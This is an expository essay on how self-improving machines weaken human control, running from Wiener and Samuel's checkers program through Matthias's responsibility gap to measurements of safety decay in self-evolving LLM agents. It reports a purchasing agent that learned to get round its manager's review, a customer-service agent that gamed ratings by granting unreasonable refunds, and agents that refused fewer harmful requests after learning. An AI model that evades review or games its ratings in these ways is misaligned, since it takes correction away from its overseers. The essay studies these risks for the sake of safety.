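| Contribution to the score | +32 | −4 |
| Same sign as delta? | No | Yes |
| *C* before | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| *C* after, with *N* = 16 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Weight after | 4 | 8 |

The two features have changed places. With the new weights, the same position would score 16 − 8 = 8, close to the score found by looking ahead. The program will now sometimes give up mobility to gain the centre, where a minute earlier it would have done the reverse. Nobody typed in the new weights, and Samuel would have had to follow the game closely to know they had changed.

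Samuel also made the program play against itself. One copy, Alpha, learned after every move, while the other, Beta, kept the same weights throughout each game and copied Alpha's whenever Alpha won. In the first 28 games, at least 20 different features ranked first at some point. Two of them returned to first place with their signs reversed, so the program now treated as disadvantages what it had earlier treated as advantages.

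Samuel's program regularly beat him for a while, but the defeat was modest. Wiener notes in a later book, *God and Golem, Inc.*, that Samuel was no expert at checkers and could beat the program again with some more practice. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* reported that a much improved version still couldn't outplay checkers masters.

### From losing a game to losing control

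In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it. Many took this to mean that a machine must always remain open to human interference. His counterexample was Samuel's program, which by his account became clearly better than its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and showed originality both in its tactics and in the weights behind its strategy. He concluded that such machines escape from "the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

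The rest of his argument doesn't depend on anyone losing a game. It runs roughly as follows:

1. When a machine improves its own policy, its designer and operator no longer understand many of the steps by which it reaches its conclusions.
2. They may be able to work these steps out eventually, but perhaps only long after the machine has finished its task.
3. People control things by feedback. They act, see what happens and correct themselves, so they need information as well as the power to act.
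4. If a machine acts faster than people can take in what it is doing, they may not know in time that they should turn it off.
5. People can therefore lose effective control of a machine even though its off switch works.

Wiener illustrates the third step with locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles and motor nerves may be healthy but the patient gets no sense of the body's position. The patient can't stand up, so missing information can be as disabling as paralysis.

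Wiener's best-known illustration is the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy who enchants a broom to fetch water while his master is away. He can't stop it, and he is close to drowning when the sorcerer returns. Wiener adds to the story that even if one of the master's books had contained the spell for stopping the broom, the boy might have drowned before he found the page.

Wiener's other example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and can sell 6,000. The unsold stock then grows by 4,000 bottles a day until somebody stops the machines. An owner who counts his stock every week has at most 28,000 bottles too many when he acts, whereas one who finds out after 180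 days has 720,000.

Even an ordinary rate of production is enough for the factory to ruin an owner who rarely checks on it. Wiener says the trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is slower.

The factory's goal is also wrong, since the owner wanted profit but asked for bottles. Wiener warns that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that they have given it the purpose they really want. *God and Golem* makes the same point with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. People usually get what they want by comparing each intermediate result with what they expected, so that they can turn back. If the owner counts his bottles every week, he will soon see any mistake in his goal, but otherwise he has to state it correctly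 the first time.

### The clever slave and the obedient broom

Wiener also argues by comparing machines with slaves. He condemns slavery as cruel but also finds it self-contradictory, because a master wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He says a Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions. He expects machines to come closer to dominating people as they become more capable.

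This is the weakest part of the article. The Greek had aims of his own before he was enslaved, and his intelligence helped him pursue them. Samuel's program became more skilful without gaining any new aims, so in this program, at least, skill and obedience increased together. Samuel points out that if he had reversed the sign of the piece-advantage term, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and that learning would only have made it better at losing them.

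The comparison with the Greek slave also doesn't fit Wiener's other examples well. The broom and the bottle factory are perfectly subservient, and they cause harm because they do exactly what they are told, whereas the slave would presumably have stopped carrying water when the floor was wet.

Part of the argument survives. A master who can't follow his adviser's reasoning has to accept the advice or do without it, and if he always accepts it, the adviser is in effect deciding for him, even if the adviser is entirely loyal. But then the master has lost control because he doesn't understand the advice. This is the first step of the argument from feedback, and the conflict between intelligence and obedience adds little to that argument.

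### What Samuel denied

Samuel's refutation appeared on 16 September 1960. As quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie, it does not work by magic", and that it has no will. He argued that nothing comes out of it that people haven't put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Anyone who believes otherwise, Samuel wrote, either believes in magic or believes that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

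Samuel reaffirms the assumption that Wiener had tried to refute. He also rejects the comparison with slaves and genies, on the grounds that they have wills and machines do not. He could hardly deny that the program had beaten its programmer, because he had reported it himself the year before.

Whether anything new comes out of a machine depends on what "put in" means. Samuel put in the rule for changing the weights but not the weights it eventually produced, and many of the moves that shaped those weights came from opponents. Everything the program did followed from its rules and its games, as the theorems of geometry follow from the axioms, but someone can write down the axioms without knowing the theorems. In *God and Golem*, Wiener grants that in one sense the designer has built in all of the machine's intelligence, but adds that if Samuel had foreseen all the program's new habits, he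 should have beaten it easily.

The program's timings show how large the gap can be. According to Samuel, it took 7.5 milliseconds to score a position with 16 features and about 30 seconds to choose a move, so it could score at most 4,000 positions per move. If Samuel had needed one minute to score each of these by hand, predicting a single move could have taken him nearly three days, too long to do during a game, even though he had put everything into the program himself.

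Others soon agreed with Wiener on this point. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the British statistician I. J. Good recalled a cliché from early computing conferences, that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do except when it goes wrong. He thought in 1962 that the cliché was becoming less convincing, because programs now played checkers and some had found better proofs than their programmers would have thought of. He also suggested that people would tend to say a machine had made a judgement when its designers didn't fully understand the logic of its decision. He expected such cases to result from reinforcement, meaning learning by reward. These decisions go beyond surprising moves, which a designer can often explain afterwards. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky also called the belief behind the cliché false. *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for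 Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas* (Minsky, 1967) argues that it confuses form with content, because a programmer has to obey a strict grammar but can use it to express a vague idea.

Samuel is more convincing when he denies that machines have wills of their own, at least for the machines of 1960. But Wiener's argument hardly depends on their having wills. The bottle factory is just the kind of machine Samuel describes. It has no will, doesn't malfunction, and makes only the bottles its owner asked for, yet he still goes bankrupt. Samuel's statements about will and magic don't bear on how quickly the owner learns of his mistake.

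Samuel and Wiener disagreed less on this than the word "refutation" suggests. In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) endorsed its view that machines threaten people only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". He nevertheless thought that Wiener had later developed an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation, and that events had shown his fears to be largely unjustified. The lack of catastrophes counts against anyone who predicted them for the 1970s, but Wiener's main claim was conditional, about what happens when machines act faster than people can understand them. Twenty years without a disaster could refute that claim only if people had let machines run in this way.

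### What Samuel lost and what he kept

If Samuel could have predicted every move the program would make, he could have played as well as it did by making the same moves himself. Losing to it therefore shows that he couldn't predict its moves in the time a game allows, but he may still have been able to stop or change it.

Samuel's paper gives good evidence that he could do both. The program regularly printed its 12 leading features with their correlations, so he could see what it had learned. The learning was erratic in the first series of games, and he traced this to several causes, including bad play by opponents, which often misled the program, and the program's habit of giving new features too much weight on too little evidence. He made the program adjust less when a position turned out better than it had predicted, and had it bring in a new feature every 32 moves instead of every eight.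 The learning was much more stable in the next 28 games. Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six, compared with 16 wins and 12 losses in the first series. Samuel could also suspend the learning to test the program, or restore an earlier state by hand if the learning went wrong.

This is a working control loop. Samuel also controlled the goal, because the program could not alter the piece-advantage term. Wiener's phrase "completely effective control" is accurate only if complete control includes knowing each move in advance. Samuel deliberately gave up that foreknowledge, since a program whose every move he could foresee would have been no better at checkers than he was. The philosopher Andreas Matthias later based an argument about responsibility on the same loss of predictability. Anyone who builds a machine to find better answers than their own also chooses to give up this foreknowledge, but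 can still keep the power to correct the machine.

However, the off switch wasn't part of the game. The program's score depended only on the board, so nothing it learned could help it keep Samuel away from the console. In the warehouse, by contrast, the manager's review affected the purchasing agent's score, and the agent learned to get round it, so being outplayed did mean losing control. People can therefore count on controlling a machine they can't predict only to the extent that what it learns about is separate from their means of stopping it.

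### When correction comes too late

Even with that separation intact, Wiener's point about speed still holds. People can keep a machine within bounds if they know beforehand what it will do, or if they can see what it does and correct it before the harm is serious. Learning makes the machine harder to predict. Samuel could manage without prediction because he could still correct his program in time. A bad move in checkers could lose at most a game, and he could study the printout the next day.

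The second safeguard works only if noticing the problem, deciding what to do and carrying it out together take less time than the machine needs to do serious harm:

*t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *t*(harm)

An off switch shortens only the third of these times. The owner of the bottle factory could have stopped his machines in a minute, but he took six months to notice the problem. Learning can lengthen the second of these times as well, because someone who no longer understands the machine's policy needs longer to tell a clever move from a mistake.

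One objection is that a simple device could make the correction instead of a person. It could halt the factory whenever the warehouse held more than 50,000 bottles, and it would act as fast as the machines do. In *God and Golem*, Wiener calls such "failsafe" devices legitimate and useful against a danger that people already understand, but he thinks they are of very little value against one that nobody has recognised. The limit on bottles would have saved the owner from overproduction, but not from a machine that had found a way to make more bottles by using thinner glass. Wiener is probably too dismissive here, since a cap on total spending can limit the damage from many errors that nobody has thought of, although it would not reveal what had gone wrong.

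Samuel's own experiments include a small example of correction that came too late. An early version of his program compared a new score with one calculated before its latest change of weights. The weights began to swing back and forth, which Samuel compared to the instability that long delays in a feedback loop cause in electrical circuits. The program was correcting itself at full speed, with no human in the loop, and it still went wrong because its information was one move out of date.

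Speed is also a human choice. Samuel limited the look-ahead, and with it the time per move, because computer time was expensive. The owner of the bottle factory could have counted his stock every Friday. Wiener advised that people's understanding of a machine should develop in step with its performance, which may mean holding the machine back until they catch up. Someone who knows this and still runs the machine at full speed has accepted the risk that a correction will come too late, even if the machine only follows its instructions.

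## Whether learning in use transfers control away from the designer

Samuel could suspend his program's learning and study the printout before the next game. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that when machines keep learning while people depend on them, designers gradually hand control to the machines and their surroundings. Such a machine can then cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed, because nobody had enough control over it. Matthias called this the responsibility gap, and philosophers still disagree about whether it exists.

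### The argument in seven steps

Matthias starts from ordinary machines. A manual tells the operator what a machine will do, and in this way gives her control of it. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible. If it explodes, the manufacturer is, because people don't expect candles to do that. No manual can list everything a learning machine will do, so this arrangement fails. His argument runs roughly as follows:

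1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it.
2. Programmers used to write every rule, but they increasingly create "software organisms" whose exact code they don't know and can't check for errors.
3. A machine that has to adapt to changing surroundings must learn while in use, so training and use are no longer separate phases.
4. It learns by trial and error, so its makers have to permit errors.
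5. What it learns depends on the people and situations it meets, so part of the makers' control passes to the environment.
6. Human supervision of the machine is often impossible or uneconomic.
7. Doing without such machines is not an acceptable option.

He concludes that machines will cause more and more harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible, and that we must find a way to deal with it in morality and law.

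Behind the second step is a short history of programming, in which the programmer gives up something new with each technique:

| Technique | What the programmer gives up | What she still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program | Nothing | Every statement |
| Expert system, which stores facts and rules as readable symbols | The order in which the program applies its rules | The facts and rules, which she can read and correct |
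| Neural network | Rules that anyone can read | The architecture, the inputs and outputs, and the training examples |
| Reinforcement learning in use | A finished product to test | The reward, and what the machine may try |
| Genetic programming, a simulated evolution that breeds programs | Writing the program | The test a program must pass to survive |
| Autonomous agent | Being there when it acts | Where she sends it and what it can reach |

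The last column shows the designer keeping more control than Matthias allows. Matthias thinks that in genetic programming the designer loses even the minimal control she had left. But somebody still has to write the test, and a program that fails it is discarded.

Each move down this table is a designer's choice. An engineer who chooses reinforcement learning for an elevator could have chosen a timetable instead, or trained the controller on recorded traffic and frozen it before installation. Permitting errors, sending an agent out of sight and saving on supervisors are also engineering choices, each made for some benefit. Matthias writes both that the designer "increasingly loses control" and that he "gradually transfers" it. The second phrase is more accurate because transferring control is something the designer does.

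### The elevator on the 34th floor

Matthias imagines an office tower with 90 floors and 16 elevators under one learning controller. During a week-long conference on floor 34, the controller should learn to leave idle elevators waiting there, and it should stop doing so when the conference ends. In another passage, an adaptive elevator leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, causing considerable financial damage. Matthias accepts the manufacturer's defence that the controller had changed its own parameters since installation, so nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented what it did.

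A small model with invented numbers shows why the makers have to permit errors. Whenever an elevator falls idle, the controller parks it either in the lobby or on floor 34. It keeps an estimate of the average wait that follows each choice, and corrects the estimate each time it makes that choice:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.2 × (observed wait − old estimate)

In a normal week, passengers wait 20 seconds after an elevator parks in the lobby and 35 seconds after it parks on floor 34, so the controller usually parks it in the lobby. During the conference, the waits are 30 and 22 seconds. The controller's estimate for the lobby soon climbs to 30, but its estimate for floor 34 stays at 35 unless it parks the elevator there. The makers therefore program it to choose the floor with the longer estimated wait one time in 20. Three tries lower the estimate for floor 34 to 32.4, 30.3 and then 28.7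 seconds, which is below the estimate for the lobby, so the controller switches to usually parking on floor 34.

In a normal week, these tries are mistakes. One parking in 20 adds 15 seconds to the wait, which raises the average wait from 20 seconds to 20.75. If the makers removed these tries, the controller would never detect the next conference.

However, the controller's measure of success is a more likely cause of the half-hour wait than an occasional badly parked elevator, which would hardly delay anyone that long. According to Matthias, these systems try to minimise overall waiting time. Suppose that fetching the executive during the lunchtime rush would delay 300 other passengers by eight seconds each, a total of 2,400 seconds. Leaving him until the rush ends adds only 1,800 seconds, so a controller that has learned its task perfectly will leave him there.

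The engineers could have told the controller to minimise the sum of the squared waits, which gives long waits much more weight. The executive's half hour then counts as 3,240,000. If the other passengers wait 28 seconds instead of 20, their delay counts as only 115,200, so an elevator fetches him at once. Engineers know that a good average can hide extreme cases, so they could have predicted that somebody would be stranded, though nobody could have predicted that it would be this man on this day.

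The manufacturer of Matthias's Mars rover has a stronger defence. The rover stores a picture of each stretch of ground it crosses, with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these to avoid difficult ground. It then falls into a hole without any command from the operator. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover gathered its misleading experience on Mars. But Matthias also describes a rover that doesn't learn and falls into a hole during a sandstorm, while its operator on Earth waits 20 minutes for each signal to arrive. He says nobody is responsible for that loss either, and society bears the cost. Machines that don't learn can therefore also cause harm for which nobody is responsible, so his argument has to be that learning makes such harm much more common.

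### How much a good average is worth

The manufacturer may not need to predict every ride, because an owner who wants short waits and nearly always gets them already controls waiting times. Matthias replies in a footnote that even if 97% of elevators operate within 1% of their optimal performance, that is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help with the question of responsibility.

This is a fair defense of the executive, because a figure about most elevators doesn't show how badly the others perform. In a city with 1,000 elevators, 30 could be stranding people every day. But ordinary elevators aren't guaranteed against errors either, and if responsibility required such a guarantee, nobody would be responsible for any machine. The owner needs a statistic about the outcome that matters, such as how many passengers wait longer than ten minutes.

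Learning makes such a statistic harder to get. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Suppose the tower has 20,000 rides a day and nobody waits longer than ten minutes. After 100 such days, a frozen controller has a record of 2 million rides, which puts the rate below about 1.5 in a million, or about one long wait a month. If the controller changes every night, each version has a record of only one day, which puts the rate below only about three long waits a day. The owner can combine the days only by assuming that a night's learning never changes the controller much, an assumption that researchers have since begun to test.

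### Limits on what a machine may learn

The fifth step equates influence with control. Traffic in the tower influences the controller, but traffic has no goals, so it can't control anything. Control passes to other people only if they can steer the learning on purpose. For example, office workers on floor 60 might discover that if they press the call button at 12:25 every day, an elevator will learn to wait for them. They would then have taken some control from the designer.

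Like Samuel, the designer gives up knowing in advance what the machine will do, but she can still limit what it learns to do. A fixed rule could send the next free elevator to anyone who has waited four minutes, whatever the controller has learned. Matthias describes a similar limit in a system that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images where no experienced pathologist is available. Its makers couldn't predict each diagnosis or control when it would be wrong, but they had a good deal of control over the kind of errors it made. They designed it to miss a cancer very rarely, and accepted more false alarms in return.

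Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) argue in *Meaningful human control* that designers should set such limits explicitly. Car makers already specify the roads and conditions in which an automated driving system may operate. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that designers also specify the morally significant situations a system may handle, and keep it within those boundaries.

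Like Wiener's failsafe devices, such limits work best against dangers that someone has foreseen. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a child. A designer who had considered only the danger of stairs might not have prevented this, although a cap on speed would have made the collision less harmful.

### The price of supervision and of doing without

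Matthias says people can't supervise a machine that has better information than they do, or one that works too fast and with too many variables, a difficulty Wiener had already described. He also rejects having an expert check every cancer diagnosis, since the machine is meant for places that have no expert.

For these reasons, nobody can approve each decision in advance, but people can still check the results. A caretaker who could never direct 16 elevators can read a list of the day's longest waits. Matthias notes that a false cancer alarm is not immediately life-threatening, so there may be time to send the sample to another hospital. Such checks cost money, and Matthias says that supervision may be impossible "for economic reasons".

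The last step, that people can't do without these machines, is also an economic judgement. In the model above, passengers would wait 30 seconds instead of 22 if the controller never learned about the conference. Over 20,000 rides a day, that adds about 44 hours of waiting, which matters, but the building would still work. Somebody at the front desk could also switch a conference setting on on Monday and off on Friday.

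The case for the cancer system is much stronger, because the alternative may be no diagnosis at all. But nothing in the example requires the system to learn after installation, so its makers could train it, test it and turn off its learning before installing it. The elevator benefits more from learning in use, but people need it less. Matthias writes only that leaving such tasks undone seems unacceptable "to most citizens today". That is a claim about what people want, and they might want these systems less if they had to pay for the errors.

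### Responsibility for putting a machine into use

In another footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive elevators if the manual doesn't properly warn of their dangers. He calls this a different point, and adds that there might have been no safe alternative. The responsibility gap depends heavily on that possibility, because if a safer system was available, whoever installed the unpredictable one chose it freely and can be held responsible for that choice.

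*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, develops this reply with the example of a driver who knows that he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car at that moment, but he knew the risk, could weigh it and decided to drive. The chapter argues that this is enough to make him responsible. The same applies to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon or a person who uses a self-driving car, because they can foresee what kinds of accidents may happen, even if not when or where.

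If this reply is right, people do lose control of the machine, but someone is still responsible for what it does. According to the chapter, though, a responsibility gap may remain if nobody could have foreseen the consequences, which might be true of the galloping dog.

The chapter's claim that the user is the most obvious culprit is more doubtful. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that people's responsibility should be proportional to their ability and authority to control the system. Somebody who sits in a self-driving car and relies on the maker's assurances has little of either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, suggest better candidates, such as a car company manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour, or the head of the safety agency that allows it. They are less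 sure about developers, who have less power over such decisions.

### Whether there is a gap at all

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, add that the idea is incoherent. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but it is impossible to blame any human for it. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and that people can have a reason to do something only if it is possible. It would then have to be possible to blame someone, which contradicts the definition.

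In their view, each apparent gap has one of two explanations. Either the harm was an accident for which nobody deserves blame, or somebody is indirectly to blame, as a drunk driver is for getting into the car. With a self-driving car, negligent engineers may be to blame.

The argument from incoherence does little to weaken Matthias's position, because he doesn't say that blame is fitting when the elevator strands the executive. He says that people who suffer such harm look for someone to hold responsible, and that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. Calling the event an accident leaves the executive in the same position.

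Veluwenkamp and Hindriks more usefully suggest looking at control before harm occurs. They say an agent has a *control gap* when its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate, which happens exactly when it exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk. Control here means the machine's own ability to act well, not people's control over the machine. An elevator that strands somebody once a year might be acceptable in an office but have a control gap in a hospital, even before a patient is harmed.

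Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close such gaps. They can try to make the machine a genuine moral agent, give its operators meaningful control, add safety barriers, or restrict where and how the machine operates. If they fail in this duty, they are in principle to blame. On this account, somebody is usually responsible when control is lacking, whereas for Matthias a lack of control removes responsibility. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

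Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that much of the debate is too narrow because it concentrates on blame. They distinguish four gaps, which the elevator can illustrate:

- *Culpability.* Nobody deserves blame for the executive's wait.
- *Moral accountability.* The building manager can't explain to him why no elevator came.
- *Public accountability.* The tower is a city hall, and officials can't justify the system to citizens because a private supplier won't disclose how it works.
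- *Active responsibility.* The engineers don't think it is their job to ask who waits longest, or they lack the ability or motivation to do anything about it.

Large bureaucracies can produce such gaps without any learning machines, because many people each contribute a little to a decision. The active responsibility gap is the most relevant to control because it concerns what people do to prevent harm. A new insurance scheme could compensate the executive, but it wouldn't by itself make anyone check the longest waits.

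Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also criticise the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI with bridges. Society accepts that a bridge sometimes collapses even though everybody took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept AI on similar terms if its risks were fairly distributed and as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this risks leaving engineers to decide how safe is safe enough, when the public should have a say. The comparison also fits learning systems badly because, unlike a bridge's design, their behaviour can keep changing after inspection.

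Part of the disagreement is about what makes a person responsible, and further evidence about learning machines is unlikely to settle it. According to Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, some philosophers think that responsibility depends on facts about a person, such as how much control she had. Others think that people are responsible because of the practices by which we hold each other responsible, such as expressing resentment. Oimann and Tollon found no author who held the second view and believed in a responsibility gap.

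### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, in which many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control but didn't agree on what it was. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for it. The paper starts from the observation that human presence isn't enough, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little.

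The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it. The system must also be one that would have responded differently if those reasons or facts had been different. One image classifier gave good answers and seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies, but it was tracking the snow in most of the wolf pictures instead of the animals.

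The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

A controller that minimises total waiting time doesn't track the reason that nobody should be stranded, even if the average wait is short. The four-minute rule would help it track that reason. Tracing would fail if the engineers and the building manager each assumed that the other understood the controller.

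Neither condition requires anyone to predict each action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system based on probabilities can satisfy tracking if it is reliable enough for its purpose. A machine can therefore surprise its designer and still be under meaningful human control, which is a good answer to Matthias's second step. But learning in use can undermine both conditions after the designer has met them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a fuel gauge that always shows 10% too much. It works for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew. With a learning system, the error can change, so even an experienced crew may misread it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that learning systems may be incompatible with meaningful human control if they can reprogram themselves in ways that may not demonstrably track the right human reasons.

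The conditions also have a moral weakness. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both, because the weapon tracks her reasons and she understands what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this because they consider meaningful control necessary but not sufficient for a good system. They also leave people to decide case by case whose reasons matter, so people who disagree about morals may disagree about whether a machine is under control.

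### Giving the machine moral judgement

If designers can't foresee everything a machine will learn, they might try to give it moral reasoning of its own, so that it keeps its behaviour within acceptable limits. This is the aim of the field of machine ethics. Van de Poel (2023) argues in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* that this approach may instead lead to more unintended consequences and less human control.

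His first reason, that nobody was close to building artificial moral intelligence, is about the technology of 2023 and may not remain true. His second reason, which doesn't depend on the date, is that even a machine with good moral abilities would face situations its designers couldn't foresee, and its development would depend on later events and choices. Moral reasoning also makes the system more complex. He notes that in the history of technology, attempts to control the environment better have often produced complicated, tightly connected systems that are more vulnerable to unexpected events.

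This supports his claim about unintended consequences better than his claim about control. A moral component that could only block the machine's own actions might leave people with as much control as before. The risk of losing control is greater if it can also overrule people. Suppose the elevator controller learns to judge whose errand is most urgent. It might fetch the executive at once. A manager who wants to treat everyone equally would then have to correct the controller's moral judgements, which she can't read, as well as its traffic predictions. If the moral judgements also change with experience, she has to keep up with changes in both.

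Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, by contrast, count moral agency among the ways to close a control gap. They mean the machine's control over its own conduct, while van de Poel means people's control over the machine. The two views are compatible, because a machine could gain the first kind of control while people lost the second.

Van de Poel would rather have designers fix a few "meta-values", such as reversibility, transparency and accountability, that the system's learning can't change. He accepts that this won't prevent every unintended consequence, and that leaving people room to intervene will sometimes allow misuse. In the tower, this could mean letting the controller learn anything about traffic but not letting it alter the log of its own changes or the command that restores last Friday's settings.

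## What happens to safety when systems keep learning

Matthias argued in 2004 that useful machines would have to learn while people were using them, and he illustrated the dangers with imagined elevators and rovers. Researchers can now measure some of these dangers. They test how often an AI agent refuses harmful requests, or checks with its user before a risky step, then let it learn from its work and test it again. In most published comparisons, the agent becomes less careful, even when the work it learned from was harmless.

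### Where an agent keeps what it has learned

The agents in these studies are programs in which a language model chooses the next action, such as opening a web page, running code or sending an order. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, divide such an agent into four parts that can change: the model's weights, its stored memories, its tools, and its workflow, meaning the steps it goes through to complete a task. If θ stands for all four, τ for the record of a task and *r* for the feedback, learning is an update rule:

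θ′ = *f*(θ, τ, *r*)

The purchasing agent's nightly update has the same form, except that θ now covers more than weights. A reviewer can read some of these parts much more easily than others:

| What changes | Example in the warehouse | What a reviewer can read |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The agent comes to favour suppliers who deliver early | Almost nothing, so she has to test the agent's behaviour |
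| Memories | A note that the manager dislikes questions about small orders | The note, in plain English |
| Tools | A script that compares quotes and orders from the cheapest supplier | The code, if she can program |
| Workflow | The agent drafts three orders and sends the one that a second check prefers | The list of steps |

The update rule *f* can also change. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that parts of *f* may belong to θ, so an agent may rewrite its own learning procedure.

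Several companies already offer systems that keep learning. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on customers' reactions and can release new weights as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues). In a trial, Composer's edits stayed in customers' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that goes through an agent's past sessions and reorganises its memories. Customers can let it change the memories automatically or review the changes first.

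Microsoft's tool proposes and ranks changes to an agent's instructions, skills and model, though this feature was still in preview in November, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026). Riley's *Kore.ai launches Autoloop to keep tuning enterprise AI agents* (2026) describes a similar product that tunes companies' agents after launch.

### Safeguards that wore away

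Shao and colleagues found some of the largest declines in safety in an agent that changed only its memory. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large coding model, and spent three rounds on ordinary software repairs, writing down strategies that had helped. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the repairs and 54.4% afterward, when it could use its notes. The share of these requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

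Another agent, built on Qwen2.5-72B, changed only its workflow. An optimiser searched for 20 rounds for a workflow that would score better on programming exercises, and chose one that drafts three answers and then combines them. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step favoured more detailed answers, which could be more harmful when the request was for malicious software.

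Changes to weights caused a more gradual decline. Every model that trained on data it had generated gave fewer safe answers afterwards. Shao and colleagues tested two of these models every ten steps over 200 steps of training and found a clear downward trend. By contrast, a simulated customer-service agent with a memory stayed stable for 50 rounds, then got much worse within ten more. It had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

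This evidence varies in strength. The customer-service result rests on ten test questions and one simulated run. The self-training and the workflow search took place in a laboratory without real users, so they only approximate learning in deployment. In the experiment on tools, agents made a tool for one task and reused it for a second, and on average they carried out 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely. Because that experiment compared eight models with one another, rather than the same model before and after learning, it shows that models often write and use tools insecurely, but not that experience makes them less secure.

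### Why harmless experience has this effect

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents learn only from benign tasks, to rule out harmful experience as the cause of any loss of safety. They kept the weights of seven models fixed and gave each a memory of earlier work, either 812 tasks on realistic websites or 269 chores in a simulated home. Then they gave the agents harmful instructions and measured the attack success rate, the share of those instructions that the agents carried out.

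The rate rose for all seven models on all three tests. Some of the increases were small. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, went from 17% to 23% on a set of 100 harmful browser tasks, which on its own could be chance. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for increases in all 21 comparisons.

Agents with memories also read longer prompts, and long prompts can make a model perform worse whatever they contain. Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced the memories with an equally long expansion of the ordinary instructions. In this comparison the agents added to their memories as they worked, and the attack success rates on the browser tasks were:

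| Model | Before learning | With memories | With other text of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Most of the increase therefore came from the content of the memories. Memories of completed tasks describe how to do things but rarely when to stop. Annotators examined the cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the memory supplied either a general procedure or a step, such as lighting something, that is harmless in one place and dangerous in another. Retrieving more memories at once made the agents even less safe.

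A third group of cases made up 18% to 39% of the changes in the household test, depending on the model. These changes happened mainly because the memory had corrected the format of the agent's answers, which let it finish tasks it used to bungle. The agents had been safe partly because they were incompetent, so almost any improvement would have made them somewhat less safe.

Safety declined mostly early on, then levelled off without recovering. In the longest run, more than 800 steps with Qwen3-32B, the attack success rate rose from about 52% to just over 55%. A rise of about three percentage points in one model is modest evidence, but it fits a lasting shift better than a runaway decline.

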